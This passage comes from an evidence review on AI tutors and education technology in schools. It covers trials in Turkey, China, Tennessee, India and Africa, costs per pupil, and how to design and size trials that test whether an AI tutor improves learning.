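Pupils' most common message to plain GPT-4 was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT-4 gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time. Pupils could therefore have done badly on the exam because GPT-4 taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers and missed the practice.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compares problems that GPT-4 usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. During practice, pupils who used GPT-4 scored about 45 points lower on a problem if its reasoning was always wrong than if it was always right, after adjusting for how hard other pupils found the problem. This suggests that pupils copied a great deal. GPT-4's errors made much less difference to scores on the matching exam questions.

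The estimates imply that even if GPT-4 had made no mistakes, pupils would have lost 3.5 points on the exam, about two-thirds of the full 5.4-point loss. The 3.5-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it supports the copying explanation but doesn't prove it. The trial also can't show which safeguard mattered more, because the hint-only tutor both withheld answers and was given the correct solutions.

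Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which could make copying harder to notice. By the same estimates, a plain chatbot that made no mistakes would have raised practice scores by 36 points, as much as the hint-only tutor did, so a teacher looking at the practice work could not have told the two groups apart.

Asking the pupils would not have revealed the effect on their learning either. Those with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-only tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. The helpfulness ratings that some developers of AI tutors publish could be wrong in the same way.

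The trial took place in one school, and it doesn't show how long the harm lasted because pupils took each exam straight after practising. Ordinary chatbots don't always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also reports an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. Those with an ordinary AI tool scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. These students were adults reading about something new, whereas the Turkish pupils were practising methods they had to carry out themselves in the exam. A chatbot can help students understand a topic by explaining it, but students miss the practice an exercise is meant to give them if the chatbot answers it for them.

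### Homework in a Chinese county

The Turkish pupils used a chatbot for six hours at most, with a teacher in the room. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, looked at what happened when teenagers chose their own AI tools and used them at home. They studied 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90 percent of the secondary pupils in a county in central China. The county has more than a million people and an average income of just under $6,000 a head, and its classes have 50 to 60 pupils.

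In June 2025 the local education bureau asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. About 80 percent had started by then, compared with almost none in 2022. The researchers matched the answers to up to three years of records for each pupil, including monthly closed-book exams, homework marks, and the times pupils opened and submitted each assignment.

The researchers compared changes in scores, a method called difference-in-differences, because pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI. If a pupil started using AI in October 2024, for example, they took the change in that pupil's exam score from September 2024 to April 2025 and subtracted the average change over the same months among pupils who never started. The difference is the effect of AI if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without it.

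Between six and ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18 percent higher and they finished each assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. Their exam scores were 20 percent lower. The losses differed between subjects and pupils:

| | Fall in monthly exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Science and mathematics | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
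| Lower-secondary pupils | 24% |
| Upper-secondary pupils | 17% |
| Top third of pupils before AI | 24% |
| Bottom third of pupils before AI | 16% |
| Boys | 22% |
| Girls | 18% |
| Up to one hour of AI a week | 5% |
| Five hours or more a week | 30% |

Strong pupils lost the most here, whereas in Nigeria and Sierra Leone they gained the most from supervised sessions. Perhaps the strong pupils here had been learning more from their homework, so they lost more by not doing it. Boys lost more than girls mainly because they used AI for more hours.

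Most users seem to have let the chatbot do their homework. After more than five months with AI, 81 percent of users finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the fastest pupils without it. These users got high homework marks and very low exam scores. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. This doesn't prove that making pupils spend longer would restore their scores, because those who spent longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with a chatbot.

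The figures for these slower users are weak evidence that AI helps pupils who use it well, although some commentators have cited them as such. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay highly critical of AI in schools, reports Strömberg's reply that only 20 users ever spent 75 minutes on an assignment, and each did so in only one month. The essay overstates the harm by saying that half of all pupils had fully outsourced their homework. The paper's figure is half of those who had used AI for more than five months, and many of the county's pupils had started more recently or not at all.

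The schools had little reason to notice the decline, because homework marks were rising and each teacher usually saw results in only one subject, where a fall of this size over six months is unusual but not extraordinary. The researchers estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4 percent by June 2024 and by 9.9 percent a year later. The county had monthly exams and a digital system for marking them. A school that relies on homework and one year-end exam would notice such a decline later.

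#### How far the evidence goes

The study has several strengths for one that was not randomized. Before they started using AI, users had almost the same exam scores and trends as pupils who never used it. The loss grew with hours of use. It was also about as large on county-wide exams, so changes to individual teachers' tests did not cause it.

Something else could still have both led pupils to use AI and lowered their scores. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents leaving to work in another part of China. The researchers reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI saw their scores fall by more than 20 percent in six months, even in the early years, when most pupils had not started using it. This is good evidence that family troubles don't explain the whole effect, though they could explain part of it.

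The size of the loss is more doubtful. A 20 percent fall in the average exam score equals 1.4 SD, which the World Bank contrasts with the gain of 0.31 SD in Nigeria. But the Chinese figure is based on each pupil's average across seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between pupils than scores in one subject, so the same fall is larger when measured in SD. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 SD. That is still very large given that pupils saved only 5 to 6 percent of their total study time on these assignments, as Strömberg and colleagues calculate. They suggest that pupils also used AI for other schoolwork and learned less in class because they had not practised.

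The earliest estimates are particularly hard to believe. Pupils who said they had started using chatbots in September 2022 had lost about 25 percent by February 2023. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, and pupils in China had to get around a ban to use it. Doubao, one of the tools the pupils used most, launched in August 2023. Few of them can have been giving their homework to a capable chatbot that autumn, so either they were wrong about what they had used and when, or something else lowered their scores.

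Few pupils started that early, so the problem may not greatly affect the estimates for monthly exams. It matters more for the provincial entrance exams. The study's most quoted figures, falls of 24 percent on the high-school entrance exam and 18 percent on the college entrance exam, are for pupils who said they had used AI for at least two years. Those pupils would have had to start by June 2023, before Doubao existed. Across all users, the estimated fall on both exams was 7 percent.

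The direction of the result is credible because it agrees with the Turkish trial, in which classes did not choose whether to have the chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, offers similar evidence from the United States. FutureEd describes it as a further sign that students are using AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. A ministry could reasonably act on the risk, but it should not assume that its pupils would lose a fifth of their marks.

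### A tutor that pupils seldom asked in Tennessee

Khan Academy designed its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to avoid this kind of copying by asking questions and giving hints instead of supplying the answer. *One Click Away*, by the economists Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, reports on its use in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight.

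In each school, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available beside each exercise. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, a mixture of teaching, worksheets and other practice software, so no group used Khan Academy without access to Khanmigo.

Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week and gained an average of 0.06 SD in a school year. In the second year, when they practised more, the gain was 0.08 SD. The two-year average is marginally significant, and the results of the state mathematics test, which the researchers had named as a second main outcome, are not yet available.

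To judge what Khanmigo added, the researchers compared their result with an earlier study of Khan Academy without it. That study was not randomized, but it used the same mathematics test. It found an average gain of 0.005 SD per hour of practice, and up to 0.009 SD in the classes that used the time best. The gain with Khanmigo was 0.007 SD per hour, the same as for Mindspark in Rajasthan, which had no chatbot, though the tests and pupils there were different. The comparison can't rule out a small benefit from Khanmigo, but Khan Academy alone could explain the gain.

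Pupils seldom talked to the tutor, Khanmigo. Of the 563 pupils with detailed records in the second year, 96 percent sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days. Even after getting an exercise wrong, the typical pupil turned to it just 17 percent of the time. Most messages contained little mathematical thinking.

| Messages to Khanmigo | Share |
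|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or some reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

Khanmigo's question may have needed only a bare answer, so the first row doesn't necessarily mean that pupils weren't trying. But some had clearly lost patience. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the pupil's identity, a pupil demanded the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in redoing it.

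The sessions were compulsory, supervised and free to the pupils. This was enough to get them practising, as supervised sessions had been in Uttar Pradesh, but each pupil still had to decide whether to ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that struggling pupils avoid asking because it takes effort now for an uncertain benefit later.

Khan Academy had come to a similar view before the results appeared. Its leaders said in 2026 that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most pupils, who often could not think what to ask. At the end of January, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages. It has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in during practice without waiting for a question. This version may do better, but the trial did not test it because it was introduced after the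 sessions had ended.

### Help after a mistake

An experiment in the same Tennessee district compared the same software with and without AI help, which the two-year trial had not done. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils to practise with or without AI support on a platform called NUMI. They also varied whether pupils had to master an exercise before moving on. A week later, pupils took a test that included both practised and unpractised material.

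Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. The benefit was clearest after a mistake, when they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to return to a correct answer. They also spent longer on each question where they received help, so they got somewhat less practice.

The results a week later were much weaker. Requiring mastery did not raise scores by itself. Pupils who had both AI and the mastery requirement did somewhat better, mainly on one of the exercises they had practised. But this gain was only marginally significant, and it was the most encouraging of several comparisons, which makes it more likely to be due to chance. The experiment suggests that AI can help pupils recover from mistakes when the software builds that help into the exercise, but it is not yet good evidence that they remember more.

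### Answers or hints

These studies pose a dilemma for anyone choosing an AI tutor, because pupils readily use a chatbot that gives answers, even though it can leave them knowing less, and many ignore a safer tutor that withholds answers. Strömberg and colleagues note that tutoring tools were often free or cheap in China too, yet most pupils used general chatbots that gave quick answers.

The evidence that pupils avoid tutors that withhold answers is less direct. The Tennessee trial didn't test a version of Khanmigo that gave answers, so we can't tell whether pupils would have used one more. Only a small share of their messages asked for the answer, and many pupils may have disliked typing to a chatbot or preferred to guess again. In Turkey, pupils must have used the hint-only tutor a good deal to more than double their practice scores. They were there for a whole session, and the practice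 counted towards their grades. In Sierra Leone, the lesson consisted of working with Gemini, whose Guided Learning setting also withheld most answers. Pupils will use a hint-only tutor when the task requires it, though using one did not raise exam scores in Turkey.

A tutor could also give the answer after a real attempt. The prompt in the Nigerian programme allowed Copilot to do this after a second wrong reply. This might keep a stuck pupil from giving up, but a pupil could also type two wrong answers to get the solution. None of these trials compared this kind of tutor with one that never gives answers.

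Schools can choose the settings only on tablets and accounts they control. A pupil who gets hints from the school's tutor in the morning may get full answers from another chatbot on a relative's phone that evening. The World Bank warns that the effects of such use could outweigh the gains from carefully designed programmes. Fewer children in the poorest districts have a phone and data for homework, which gives their schools some time to prepare, but in the Chinese county chatbot use rose from almost nothing to about 80 percent of pupils in under three years.

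## Which conditions separated gains from failures

The programmes that offered laptops, practice software, phone lessons and AI tutors differed in supervision, which ranged from full-time to none, and in whether they added hours of study or took over existing lessons. The table shows the effects of being assigned to a programme, except for the Chinese study, which had no lottery.

| Programme | Who supervised | Lesson time | Use | Effect | Cost per pupil |
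|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, laptops | Class teachers, with little guidance | Mostly within lessons | Sessions of about 40 minutes, mainly on general programs | 0.00 SD | About $200 a laptop |
| Delhi, Mindspark | Teaching assistant | Added after school | Just over half of the sessions | Mathematics 0.37 SD, Hindi 0.23 SD | About $180 a year |
| Rajasthan, Mindspark | Lab assistant | Replaced lessons | About 32 hours of mathematics in the second year | Mathematics 0.22 SD, Hindi 0.20 SD | $78 over two years |
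| Andhra Pradesh, adaptive software | Teachers, with visiting field staff | Replaced lessons | 35 hours in 17 months | 0.43 SD | Not reported |
| Uttar Pradesh, Khan Academy | Part-time lab worker | Timetabled, plus practice outside lessons | 40 minutes a week | 0.33 SD | $14, without equipment |
| Malawi, onecourse (two schools) | Teachers in turn | Replaced other lessons | 101 hours in 13 months | Literacy 0.37 SD, mathematics 0.54 SD | $7 to $14.50 a year in the national programme |
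| Five countries, phone calls | Tutor on the line | Added, often with schools closed | About eight 20-minute calls | 0.32 SD | $11 |
| Ghana, Rori | Teachers in study hall | Added mathematics time | Up to an hour a week | 0.36 SD | About $5 a year |
| Nigeria, Copilot | Trained teachers | Added after school | 13 hours in six weeks | English 0.24 SD | $48 |
| Sierra Leone, Gemini | Teachers, with a monitor in each school | Replaced lessons | 15 hours in nine weeks | 0.26 SD | Not reported |
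| Turkey, plain GPT-4 | Teacher in the room | Replaced practice with a textbook | Six hours at most | About −0.2 SD | Not reported |
| Turkey, hint-only tutor | Teacher in the room | Replaced practice with a textbook | Six hours at most | About zero | Not reported |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | Staff of remedial sessions | Replaced other remedial work | 30 minutes a week | 0.06 SD | Not reported |
| China, pupils' own chatbots | Nobody | During homework | Pupils' choice | Exam scores 20% lower | Not reported |

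Most of the clear gains came from programmes in which an adult was responsible for making sure sessions took place. This was not enough by itself, since the Turkish pupils who lost ground with plain GPT-4 had a teacher in the room. Hours of use explain little of the difference between programmes. Pupils in Nigeria gained 0.24 SD in 13 hours, while pupils in Malawi gained 0.37 SD in literacy in 101 hours. Programmes could also succeed without adding learning time, since software that replaced lessons raised scores in Rajasthan and Sierra Leone.

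Each programme combined several conditions, so comparing programmes can't show which condition mattered. A few studies provide better evidence because they changed one condition and kept the software or the content much the same.

### When software replaces a lesson

Gyan Shala, a charity in Gujarat, India, runs low-cost schools for poor children in grades 1 to 3. *Complement or Substitute?* (Linden, 2008) tested the same mathematics software there during the school day and outside it. Two children shared each computer on a split screen, one using the keyboard and the other the mouse. The exercises roughly followed that day's lesson, and children needed no help from the teacher.

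In the 2004–05 school year, 11 of 23 schools, chosen by lottery, received the software. Gyan Shala had meant children to use it outside lessons, but local managers put it into the three-hour school day for the second half of the year. Pupils in those schools finished 0.57 SD behind the comparison pupils in mathematics. The following year, 19 of 37 schools elsewhere received it, also by lottery. Children there used it before or after their classes and finished 0.28 SD ahead of the comparison pupils.

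Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval runs from about −1.1 to −0.04 SD for use during lessons, and from −0.07 to 0.63 SD for use outside them. The gap between the two results is too large to attribute to chance, but schools were not randomly assigned to use the software during or outside lessons. The schools that used it outside lessons were more urban and had it for a full year instead of half of one.

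The loss of 0.57 SD also looks too big for the teaching that pupils missed, so the true harm was probably smaller. Linden estimates that the computers took up a third of the school day. Over half a year, that is a sixth of the year's teaching, which would hardly account for a loss that large unless most of the missed time came out of mathematics.

The direction of the result is easier to believe, because the pupils missed good lessons. Gyan Shala's teachers followed a script in 15-minute blocks, under close supervision. On an earlier test, its third-graders had outscored fourth-graders from government schools in a nearby city on almost every topic. In Rajasthan, by contrast, Mindspark replaced lessons that were several grades too hard for most of the class, and scores rose. In Sierra Leone, the comparison classes made almost no measurable progress in two months of ordinary mathematics teaching,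 so the Gemini classes had little to lose by missing half of it.

A school therefore risks little by using an AI tutor during lessons that teach pupils very little. If the lessons work well, the tutor has to be better than the teacher, so using it for practice after school is safer.

### Working through teachers or around them

*Engaging Teachers with Technology Increased Achievement, Bypassing Teachers Did Not* (Beg, Halim and colleagues, 2022) reports two trials in middle schools in Pakistan. In one, teachers used short videos in their lessons, with experts explaining topics from the syllabus. After four months, scores in mathematics and science were 0.3 SD higher, and pupils had learned 60 percent more than those in comparison schools. They were also more likely to pass the government's exams. In the other trial, pupils got similar material on their own tablets, and their scores fell by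 0.4 SD.

This comparison is also between two trials, and the tablets changed more than the teacher's role, since a pupil with a tablet can skip the explanation or open something else. The videos also improved pupil and teacher attendance, so some of the gain may have come from extra days of ordinary teaching.

Teaching without the teacher doesn't always do harm. In Malawi, teachers handed out the tablets and kept order but did not give the lesson, and in Rajasthan the lab assistants did not teach. The software in those programmes set an exercise, marked it and chose the next one, whereas a video only explains. Pupils who get only explanations probably need a teacher to build a lesson around them. When the software runs the practice, an adult who keeps the session going may be enough. In Uttar Pradesh, few pupils opened the platform without such an adult, but with part-time workers in that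 role it produced a gain of 0.33 SD. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of such programmes comes from an organisation's ability to get pupils practising regularly at the right level, and little from the software licence.

A chatbot can run practice, but only if the pupil uses it for that. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports an experiment in which British university students studied Esperanto. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT did about as well on a later test as those who could only browse the web. Students who also got brief written guidance on using it to learn scored 0.86 SD higher than the browsing group. The session lasted about 35 minutes, and the participants were adults who could read and follow instructions. In a school where many pupils can't, a teacher would have to give that guidance aloud and repeat it.

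### Exercises at the pupil's own level

*Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, by de Barros and Ganimian, is the cleanest test of a single feature. They gave Mindspark's mathematics program to 1,528 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 15 government schools in Rajasthan. A lottery within each class assigned each pupil to one of two versions. One version set exercises at the pupil's actual level, even if that was several grades below their official grade. The other kept to the official grade, though it could still slow down and review material from that grade. Neither teachers nor pupils knew which version each pupil had.

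After nine months, pupils with the personalised version were 0.05 SD ahead (95 percent interval: −0.02 to 0.13). The weakest quarter gained 0.22 SD. In the stronger half of the class, the difference was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

The average result is weaker evidence about personalisation than it seems, because pupils hardly used the software. The typical pupil spent 329 minutes on it, about five and a half hours, over nine months. In the larger Rajasthan trial, ten hours on Mindspark was associated with a gain of 0.07 SD. At that rate, five and a half hours of the complete program would add about 0.04 SD, and one feature of it should add less.

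By the same reasoning, 0.22 SD is a surprisingly large gain for the weakest pupils, and some of it may be luck. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the gain is significant only at the 10 percent level. 29 percent of the pupils missed the final test, though the share was similar in both groups. The direction of the effect makes sense, since an exercise on sixth-grade fractions is of little use to a child still working at second-grade level.

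These schools also admit pupils by an entrance exam and teach in English. Their pupils were probably stronger and closer to each other in level than those in ordinary government schools, where de Barros and Ganimian expect personalisation to help more.

### Why weak pupils gained less from chatbots

Weak pupils have often gained at least as much from practice software as strong pupils have. In Delhi the two groups gained about the same amount. In Gyan Shala's sessions outside lessons, the weakest third gained 0.47 SD, 0.35 SD more than the strongest third.

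In the two chatbot trials that report results by starting level, in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, strong pupils gained far more than weak ones.

In Sierra Leone, Google found that pupils with higher scores on an English reading test did not gain more from Gemini. Poor reading or poor English could still be a barrier, because these pupils worked in pairs and a poor reader often had a partner who could read the screen. A child alone with a phone would not have that help. The Nigerian trial doesn't show whether reading was a barrier, because its subject was English and the strong pupils were largely the good readers.

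Typing speed probably matters for the first few weeks. In Sierra Leone, the average conversation grew from about ten messages in the first two weeks, counting both sides, to 22 by the end of November. Pupils had evidently become quicker or more willing to keep going. Slow typing could have been a bigger problem in Nigeria, where the programme lasted only six weeks and many pupils had never used a computer. None of the trials measured typing speed, so this is a guess.

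The level of the work is a better explanation. In both countries, pupils started from the topic their class was studying that week. Those who nearly understood it could ask useful questions and follow the hints, but those several years behind had to realise that it was too hard and ask for something easier. Adaptive software sets the level for them, and in the experiment by de Barros and Ganimian, the pupils who benefited were the weakest.

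Gyan Shala is a partial exception, since its software followed the day's lesson and still helped the weakest children most. But those children were in second and third grade and had not had long to fall behind. The software also set every exercise rather than letting them choose. Linden cites a trial of an English programme elsewhere in India with a similar pattern, in which stronger children gained more from working at their own pace and weaker ones gained more from structured, teacher-led games.

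If this explanation is right, better models alone will not close the gap. Google also says that accuracy and clearer explanations will not be enough by themselves. A chatbot could give each pupil a short placement test and start at the level it finds, as Mindspark does. The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials did not test this.

### What a year costs

The costs in the first table are hard to compare because they cover different things. For example, the Rajasthan figure includes laptops and assistants, while the Uttar Pradesh figure is for a school that already has tablets.

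Forecasts of a programme's cost at scale are also often too low. The researchers in Delhi estimated that Mindspark could cost as little as $2 per pupil a month, or $24 a year, at large scale, according to IndiaSpend's *Tech, If Used Correctly, Could Transform Learning in India’s Govt Schools*. In Rajasthan, the cost came close to that only in the third year, when each assistant covered several schools and pupils used the software less.

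The price of running an AI model of a given quality is falling very fast, but tablets, batteries and labor are not getting cheaper nearly as quickly.

A rough budget shows how much this matters. Suppose a school has 300 pupils in six classes of 50, and each class uses an AI tutor in pairs for two 45-minute lessons a week over 36 weeks, or 54 hours a year. The assistant's wage is the one paid in Rajasthan. The number of messages is based on Sierra Leone, where pupils and Gemini exchanged about 130 messages per pupil in 15 hours. At that rate, if half the messages come from the model, it would send about 234 replies per pupil a year. The prices of the equipment, the connection and each reply are assumptions.

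| Item | School's cost per year | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Lab assistant at $150 a month | $1,800 | $6.00 |
| 30 tablets at $100, lasting three years | $1,000 | $3.33 |
| Solar panels and batteries at $3,000, lasting five years | $600 | $2.00 |
| Repairs and training | $500 | $1.67 |
| Internet at $40 a month for ten months | $400 | $1.33 |
| AI model at half a cent per reply | $351 | $1.17 |
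| Total | $4,651 | $15.50 |

If the price of the model fell by 90 percent, the school would save $1.05 per pupil, or 7 percent of the total, as long as it kept a model of the same quality. If it moved to a newer model or added voice, the bill might not fall at all.

The number of pupils who share the lab matters much more. Six classes use it for only 12 periods a week, so a school with 600 pupils could use the same room, tablets and assistant for 24 periods, at about $8.30 per pupil. The Rajasthan schools averaged about 160 pupils, and a school of that size would pay about $28 per pupil for the same equipment and staff. Small rural schools are therefore the most expensive to serve, and cheaper AI will do little to change that.

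The assistant is the largest item in the budget. Sharing one between two schools would save $3 per pupil, a fifth of the budget and nearly three times what the cheaper model would save. But in Rajasthan, use fell by about half when assistants first had to cover several schools. If use fell that much, each hour of practice would cost more, even after the savings.

At $15.50 per pupil, a gain of 0.2 SD would come to 1.6 learning-adjusted years per $100, less than the 3.6 that phone tutoring averaged. An hour with the AI tutor in the lab costs about 29 cents per pupil, compared with roughly $4 for an hour of phone calls. But to match the calls on learning per dollar, the tutor would have to raise scores by about 0.45 SD in a year, more than the average pupil gained in any of the AI trials. The real gap is probably smaller, because the phone trials used a very short arithmetic test.

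The budget also leaves out the room, the teacher's time, and the officials who would have to manage the programme across hundreds of schools.

### Schools chosen for being ready

Nearly all of these results come from schools that researchers picked for their ability to run the programme. De Barros and Ganimian required a finished building, space for a computer lab and working electricity. The state requires all its model schools to have these, but some lacked them. The larger Rajasthan trial and the Nigerian programme also chose schools with room for a computer lab. Nearly a quarter of the schools first drawn for Malawi's new national trial did not qualify.

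The excluded schools are likely to be poorer and more remote, with fewer staff to spare. A programme that raises scores by 0.3 SD in a school with power and a spare room may have no effect in a school without them.

Supervision has the strongest support, but most of the evidence comes from comparing different programmes. Programmes that could pay for assistants or monitors also tended to have researchers who checked usage data and followed up on problems. Only the Uttar Pradesh trial assigned supervisors by lottery, and it did so in boarding schools, where pupils are easy to gather for a session.

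The evidence for a contrast between adaptive software and chatbots is weaker still. The trials took place in different countries, with pupils of different ages, and used different tests. The chatbot programmes lasted weeks, while most of the adaptive ones lasted months or years. With more time, weak pupils might catch up as they get used to a chatbot, or fall further behind as the class moves on to harder topics.

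## How to test whether an AI tutor teaches

A ministry could learn more about AI tutors from one well-designed trial than from any comparison between programmes in different countries. The trial would give some classes an AI tutor and others the same hours with ordinary practice software, then test all the students without access to either. None of the trials in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone did this, though each had some features of a convincing test.

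| Feature | Ghana, Rori | Nigeria, Copilot | Sierra Leone, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retest months later | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Outside examiner | None reported | For the school exam only | Yes |
| Results for weak pupils | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Record of use | Not analysed | Attendance | Attendance and every conversation |
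| Comparison group with equal time | No | No | Roughly, in ordinary lessons |

### Why each feature matters

The exam without AI matters most, because a chatbot can improve pupils' work without teaching them anything. In Turkey, plain GPT-4 raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. At an American university, AI feedback on mathematical proofs raised homework marks but not exam marks, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues in Stanford University's November 2026 review of the evidence. Pupils' opinions are no substitute for an exam. In an English trial with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, those who studied a text with only a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

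Pupils also forget, so a gain on the last day may be gone by the next school year. The Stanford review found gains that lasted between three days and a week, but no evidence of any that lasted longer. In one study it covers, Brazilian undergraduates who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had used ordinary sources.

An outside examiner is necessary because developers know what their tool teaches and can write a test to fit. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) criticises earlier studies of essay-marking software for measuring progress with the software's own scores. Pupils who practise with such a program may learn what raises its score instead of how to write. Some developers now avoid this problem by using an outside test. Eedi's *Launched* describes a British trial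 of the company's AI tutor, with 1,525 pupils, that uses another company's test.

An average can hide harm to some pupils. In one Turkish trial, teachers received a chatbot for preparing lessons and tests. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers were initially less effective. Researchers studying a tutor should therefore test pupils at the start and commit in advance to reporting results for the third who scored lowest. Otherwise they could look through many groups afterwards and report only those that gained.

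When a result is disappointing, records of use can help show whether the tutor taught badly or pupils never opened it. They cannot replace the exam, and J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns that engagement data alone can't show whether a programme improves outcomes. The records are also harder to use when pupils share tablets, so Google could not match conversations to test scores in Sierra Leone. Researchers could make the match if each pair of pupils entered both their pupil numbers at the start of a lesson.

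The choice of comparison group can decide the result. In one American experiment on cell division, students who used a chatbot with text and pictures outscored students who used a text-only chatbot, but not students who searched the textbook. Without the textbook group, the chatbot with pictures would have looked like a success. For a school that already has tablets, the fair comparison is practice software on the same tablets, for the same hours and with the same adult in the room. For a school without tablets, the comparison should be whatever else the money would buy, such as extra time with a teacher or weekly phone calls.

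Researchers can also test one feature of a tutor by giving both groups the same tutor and varying only that feature. In a five-month programming course in Taiwan, 770 high-school students used the same AI tutor. For half of them, the software chose the order of exercises based on their behaviour, while the others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on an exam taken without AI, and beginners gained most. Since everyone had the tutor, neither novelty nor access to a chatbot can explain the difference.

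### What the Stanford review shows

Walker and colleagues had high standards. They considered 868 new papers and accepted 32, which brought their total to 52. Even so, few of the accepted studies come close to the trial a ministry would want:

- The review's summary tables mention a delayed or retention test for only seven of the 42 studies of tools for students. The summaries are short, so there may be a few more.
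- Ten of the 28 new studies of student tools had fewer than 100 participants.
- Most of the new studies took place in universities, and far more of them measured science or computing than reading or arithmetic.
- The new studies add little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between strong and weak pupils.

The review's tables list only one study in Africa, Google's in Sierra Leone. The Nigerian and Ghanaian trials are missing, probably because the reviewers mainly search one archive of unpublished papers. There is therefore slightly more evidence from poor regions than the review suggests, but still not much.

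Several studies in the review made a fair comparison between an AI tool and ordinary study materials or a standard practice platform, and found no immediate benefit from the AI. Others did find a benefit, including some that also tested students a few days later. But many of these studies were too small to detect a modest difference, so those that found no benefit may have missed one.

### How many classes a trial needs

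A trial's effective size depends mostly on the number of classes, because pupils in the same class tend to get similar scores. The intraclass correlation, which also widened the uncertainty in the Ghanaian trial, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.2 and pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, class averages will typically differ from the overall average by about 9 points, even without a programme.

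When a lottery gives half the classes the tutor, the usual formula is:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(4 ÷ classes) × (correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ pupils per class)]

The 2.8 reflects two conventions. Researchers accept a 5 percent risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For 48 classes of 30 pupils and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives:

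2.8 × √[(4 ÷ 48) × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 30)] ≈ 0.385 SD

A trial of this size would therefore often miss a gain of 0.3 SD, which is larger than the one Google found. Doubling the class size to 60 lowers the smallest detectable effect only to 0.37 SD, while doubling the number of classes lowers it to 0.27 SD.

Testing students before the trial helps just as much and costs far less. If starting scores explain half of the variation in final scores, both between and within classes, researchers can adjust for them and detect an effect of 0.27 SD with the 48 classes. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows for smaller effects.

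| Effect to detect | Classes without a starting test | Classes with a starting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 79 | 39 |
| 0.2 SD | 178 | 89 |
| 0.1 SD | 711 | 355 |

Halving the effect a trial must detect quadruples the number of classes it needs. This is a particular problem for the fair comparison with practice software, because both groups should learn something and the difference between them may be small. If software raises scores by 0.2 SD and an AI tutor by 0.3, the trial needs about 355 classes, or more than 10,000 pupils, to detect the difference reliably. A ministry would learn little from a 48-class trial that found no significant difference.

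Results for weak pupils are easier to get. If the trial measures the effect on only the weakest ten pupils in each of the 48 classes, the smallest effect it can detect rises only from 0.385 to 0.43 SD, because the number of classes stays the same. This assumes that scores within a class are as correlated among the weakest pupils as among all pupils.

The correlation is hard to guess in advance. For Sierra Leone, Khawar and colleagues assumed 0.07 after allowing for starting scores, which gives the 0.257 SD in their registration. Valdés Aspillaga and colleagues planned their science trial in the Lucknow school network using 0.241, a figure from an earlier trial there that also allowed for starting scores. Those schools sort pupils into classes by ability, so the classes differ more than usual. A ministry whose schools do the same should plan for a larger trial.

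### When the model changes during the trial

A school trial can take years, while AI companies replace their models every few months. In *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue that traditional randomized trials are too slow for AI tools. They propose building evidence in stages and studying how a tool works before testing whether it is effective.

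In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google allowed the change deliberately, because an ordinary class would also have got the update. The trial therefore can't show which model taught better. Keeping the old version would have given a clearer result, but for a product that schools might soon be unable to get. Google's choice suits a ministry better, as long as researchers record the date of the change and check the conversations before and after it. A new model that gave away answers more freely, for example, could make a helpful tutor harmful partway through the trial.

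Part of a trial's result still applies after a new model comes out. Whether teachers hold the sessions, whether pupils can read the replies and whether weak pupils fall behind depend largely on the school and the lesson design, which change more slowly than the software.

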